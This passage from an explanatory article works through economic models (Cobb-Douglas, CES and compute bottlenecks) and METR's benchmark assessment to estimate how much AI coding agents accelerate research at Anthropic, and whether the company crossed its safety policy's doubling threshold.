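With M = 8 and b = 50%, this is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. Under Cobb-Douglas, the best split of researchers' time doesn't depend on how fast coding gets, so they still code for half the day, producing eight times as much code and the same amount of other work.

The 50% is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the uplift depends heavily on it. The uplift is 1.87x if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, and 4.29x if they spent 70%. Any share below a third gives less than 2x.

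Old telemetry could narrow this range. A company that kept editor logs and calendars from before coding agents became common could use them to estimate how its researchers divided their time, without asking anyone to imagine working without AI. The estimate would probably overstate the share of time spent on computer work, because such records leave out thinking away from the computer, but it would still be better than a poll of what people find reasonable.

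### When researchers change how they spend their time

Researchers may not keep the same split. Kwa therefore also used a more general equation with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

research output = [b × code^ρ + (1 − b) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily more code can make up for less of the other work. If σ is below 1, extra code is worth little without more ideas and analysis, so researchers spend less of their time coding once AI speeds it up. If σ is above 1, they spend more. At exactly 1, the equation becomes Cobb-Douglas.

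For researchers who divide their time in the best way, the uplift is:

U = [b × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ − 1))

With σ = 2 and a coding speedup of 4.8x, for example, the uplift is 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5, or 2.9x. Kwa calculated which coding speedup and which split of time would produce eight times as much code at each elasticity:

| Elasticity σ | Implied coding speedup | Coding share with AI | Researcher uplift |
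|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 0.7 | 12.5x | 32% | 2.80x |
| 1.0 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 1.5 | 5.7x | 70% | 2.86x |
| 2.0 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3.0 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Telemetry would help here because it can measure the third column. The rise in code equals the coding speedup times the change in coding's share of the day, so:

g = M × b / s

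With M = 8 and b = 50%, the speedup g is 4/s, where s is the share of their time that researchers now spend coding. If logs show that this share is 17%, the speedup is about 23x and the elasticity σ is about 0.5. A share of 50% implies an elasticity of 1, and a share of 83% implies 2. For b = 50%, the formula is σ = 1 + ln[s/(1 − s)] / ln g.

Kwa has no such logs, but thinks it is reasonable to assume that Anthropic's contributors spend more than 17% of their time coding and that AI speeds up their coding by less than 23x. These assumptions imply an elasticity of 0.5 or more. They rule out an elasticity of zero, because code would then be useful only in fixed proportion to other work. Researchers could at most double their other work, even if they gave up coding entirely, so they would have no reason to more than double their code.

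The last column hardly changes, partly by luck. The uplift is least sensitive to the elasticity when code output has risen by a factor of e² (about 7.4), and Anthropic's eightfold rise is close to that. If code output rose twentyfold, the split of researchers' time would matter a great deal, with elasticities of 0.5 and 2 giving uplifts of 3.4x and 6.0x.

The split also matters if an analyst has only a coding speedup, which is what most telemetry studies try to measure. Suppose the analyst finds, using logs and an LLM judge, that AI makes coding eight times as fast. The same two elasticities give a researcher uplift of 2.2x or 4.5x. Kwa therefore prefers measuring code output to measuring coding speed, since output also reflects how much time researchers think coding deserves.

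Idle cutoffs would also distort the coding share. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding with AI, and half of that time is silent checking, which the log omits. The log then records 25 minutes of coding for every 50 minutes of other work, so coding's share appears to be 33% instead of 50%. The implied coding speedup rises from 8x to 12x, and the elasticity falls from 1 to about 0.7. The estimated researcher uplift barely changes, but only because the code multiplier happens to be near 7.4.

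### Uneven speedups, long code and barely useful code

The calculation so far assumes that every line of code is equally valuable and equally affected by AI. Kwa relaxes this assumption by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes code, and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. For example, if AI lets researchers write a plotting script 27 times as fast, it lets them write the code for a large training run three times as fast.

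| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4x | 2.1x | 2.33x |
| 70% | 13.8x | 2.4x | 2.39x |
| 50% | 22.6x | 2.8x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9x | 3.6x | 2.66x |
| 10% | about 139x | 5.2x | 3.08x |

Kwa considers only shares from 30% to 90% plausible, which gives an uplift between 2.33x and 2.66x. The cube root is a guess, which a company could test by estimating time savings separately for code that feeds into large experiments and code that doesn't.

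AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Their pull requests added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking 1.83 as a rough central value, Kwa cuts the rise in code from 8x to 4.4x. The uneven model then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

Some evidence suggests that the correction should not be much larger. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, and according to Kwa the newer models aren't much wordier, so the later growth is mostly real. Even if all of the initial 2.5-fold rise were padding, useful code would have risen 3.2-fold, and the simple model would give 1.8x. But researchers who no longer have time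 to read their agents' code may let it get longer.

A company could easily measure verbosity by asking an AI system to delete as many lines as possible from samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do. If the human code shrinks from 100 lines to 80 and the AI code from 100 to 50, the AI code uses 1.6 times as many lines for the same functionality.

It's harder to measure how much of the new code was worth writing. METR's staff now produce things they would never have written by hand, such as a chart of the dependencies between a project's tasks, or code that completely reworks a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa suggests that such code may be only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. If half of the eightfold output were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the total would be worth 4.4 times the old output, about the same reduction as for verbosity.

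We can infer a lower limit on that value from the tasks people choose. If somebody chooses to spend an hour with an agent on work that would have taken 25 hours by hand, the result should be worth at least as much as an hour of ordinary coding. Each of those 25 hours would then count for at least 4% of an ordinary hour. This assumes that researchers choose tasks for their research value, but they may also choose them because coding with agents is fun.

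Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Nate Rush, who worked on both of METR's trials, found a 2x uplift plausible but thought that Kwa relied too much on a single measure. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x. Rush also worried about whose output the figure covers, because if much of the extra code comes from people who build products, research has sped up less than the total suggests.

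| Assumptions | Rise in useful code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| All code equally valuable, no gain elsewhere | 8x | 2.83x |
| Same, but AI also makes other work 1.3x as fast | 8x | 3.22x |
| Uneven speedups | 8x, less valuable on average | 2.33x–2.66x |
| Uneven speedups and 1.83x verbosity | 4.4x | 1.84x–2.08x |
| Rush's example, in the simple model | 2.5x | 1.58x |

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, and probably more than 2x. Rush's corrections are not extreme, so an uplift below 2x in mid-2026 is quite possible if AI did little for work other than coding. The 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in March could be accurate only if AI helped a lot with that work.

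### Computing power as the second input

Faster researchers have more ideas to test, but each test still needs chips. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's post on the 4x poll, treats research as another Cobb-Douglas function:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means serial uplift. If compute stays the same, Kwa's 2.83x becomes 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77x.

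The 1.77x figure covers only the pace of research. If larger training runs account for a third of AI progress, as Greenblatt assumes, overall progress would be 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5 times as fast. Kwa estimates that Anthropic would double its pace at a researcher uplift of about 3.5x, but this estimate also leaves out training runs.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and regards 0.3 and 0.7 for labour as somewhat plausible. They make a big difference:

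| Exponent on labour | Pace of research at 2.83x uplift | Pace of overall progress | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37x | 1.24x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.77x | 1.51x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.07x | 1.71x | 3.7x |

The bottleneck could be tighter than in any of these rows, because Cobb-Douglas assumes that enough labour can make research arbitrarily fast on the same chips. If labour and compute are instead complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and the weights stay at 0.55 and 0.45, an uplift of 2.83x speeds up research by only 1.55x. An uplift of 10x gives 1.98x, and no amount of labour can raise the speedup above 1/0.45, or about 2.2x. Tadepalli quotes an Anthropic researcher who told METR that only ideas and compute, not code, now held them back, which is consistent with such a bottleneck.

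Greenblatt thinks Cobb-Douglas is closer to the truth for increases of less than about 30-fold. Compute is also growing, by about threefold a year in Kwa's estimate, which by itself would multiply the pace of research by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, research could proceed at about five times its original pace. Only the factor of two from AI labour would count as acceleration by AI.

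METR foresaw no significant shortage of experiment compute at Anthropic over the next twelve months. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, so outsiders can't check whether METR expects researchers to need less compute or the company to supply more.

Telemetry that covers only people isn't enough to tell which of these equations is right. It would also have to record how long each experiment waited for chips and how many experiments researchers abandoned or never submitted because of the wait. If waits lengthen as agents write more experiments, chips are becoming a tighter bottleneck.

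### Starting from the results

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic avoids most of these assumptions by starting with how fast the models improved. It relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

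The calculation divides the yearly rise in a company's best score in the later period by the yearly rise in the earlier one. If the score rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, the acceleration is 1.9x. This assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress at any level of the scale. The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. The public models alone could fit a pattern of steady progress with one sudden jump at Mythos Preview, but Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule this out. Adding the latest of the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

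The confidence interval doesn't cover the full range of estimates, which run from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4x when models from all developers are included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Lorica also cautions that the results may not carry over to messier work, because benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers.

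METR had better access than any other outside group, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August to October. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Most, but evidently not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment thought a doubling was likely, according to Brinsa. The result surprised some forecasters. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, as Mowshowitz notes.

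With METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, Greenblatt's formula gives the researcher uplift that each benchmark result implies:

| Benchmark progress compared with before | Part due to AI, at 80% | Implied researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x, all developers | 1.32x | 2.0x |
| 1.5x, low end of interval | 1.40x | 2.4x |
| 1.9x, main estimate | 1.72x | 3.8x |
| 2.8x, high end of interval | 2.44x | 8.1x |

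Kwa's 2.5x falls within this range, although it covers only coding and describes the spring, when Anthropic had weaker models. The agreement is too loose to confirm either calculation.

Cotra gets a much higher uplift from the same assessment. If training compute doesn't speed up, research has to go two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra puts it at perhaps 10x after several months. Anthropic staff have informally reported about 12x from internal models, but this only weakly supports Cotra's estimate, given how much developers have overestimated AI's help before.

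### What caused the acceleration

Researchers can't tell from benchmark scores alone why AI progress has sped up. If human researchers invented a better training method without AI's help, scores would rise just as they would if AI had done the work. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had already sped up on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

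METR thinks something like this happened at first. Factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and Anthropic, after interviewing the people involved, attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. METR argues that AI became the main cause later. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that the public version cites no decisive evidence for this, and Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

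METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is reasonable because details of what made its research faster would help competitors most. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not reach the same 80%.

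The most specific challenge to the 80% concerns compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli notes that this doesn't rule out growth in the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute to test their ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, research then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

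Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity and the company doubles its research compute in response. The pace of research doubles, but without the extra compute it would have risen to only 1.46 times its original level. On a logarithmic scale, the productivity increase accounts for 55% of the gain and the extra compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, which attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to research compute and the remaining 20% to other causes.

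This calculation assumes that extra compute always costs the same. In practice, a company has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers, so the cost probably rises, and the company adds less compute than the formula predicts. AI's share would then be larger. Tadepalli estimates that it would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year.

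METR may have credited AI with the effects of the additional compute, because Anthropic would have had less reason to add it without AI. Both ways of counting are legitimate, depending on the question. Compute that the company added because of AI should count in a comparison with what would have happened without AI, but not in an estimate of how fast research would go under a cap on research compute. Tadepalli's 44% is the better estimate for the capped case. Monthly records of research compute per researcher would do more to resolve this dispute than any record of how people spend their time.

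### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy bases a decision on these estimates, with a threshold of twice the baseline rate of overall progress. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version defines the baseline as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.

METR's 1.9x isn't quite comparable to the policy's measure, because METR's baseline is the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's is the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. Suppose the average was 10 points a year and the fastest sustained rate was 12. A current rate of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times METR's baseline but about 1.6 times the policy's. The 1.9x could also be too low, since AI already helped with some research by 2025 and may have raised METR's baseline.

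The threshold matters well before AI can replace researchers. In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument did not account for possible substantial acceleration before full automation.

The August report addressed acceleration, but its private version was less definite than the public statement that research was not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that Anthropic privately called its central estimate, just below two, more likely too high than too low. METR, which calculated 1.97x from one of the company's indicators, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so a firm "not yet" gave the public a misleading impression of how much Anthropic knew.

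METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold with the models it had on July 15. Cotra takes the firmer view that Anthropic had crossed it by November, based on a personal reading of METR's assessment and the policy.

In early November, Anthropic said it might soon meet the threshold, and in an amended securities filing on November 10 it said it had. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because an expected doubling is enough under the policy, Anthropic could reach that conclusion without determining how much of the observed acceleration came from AI.
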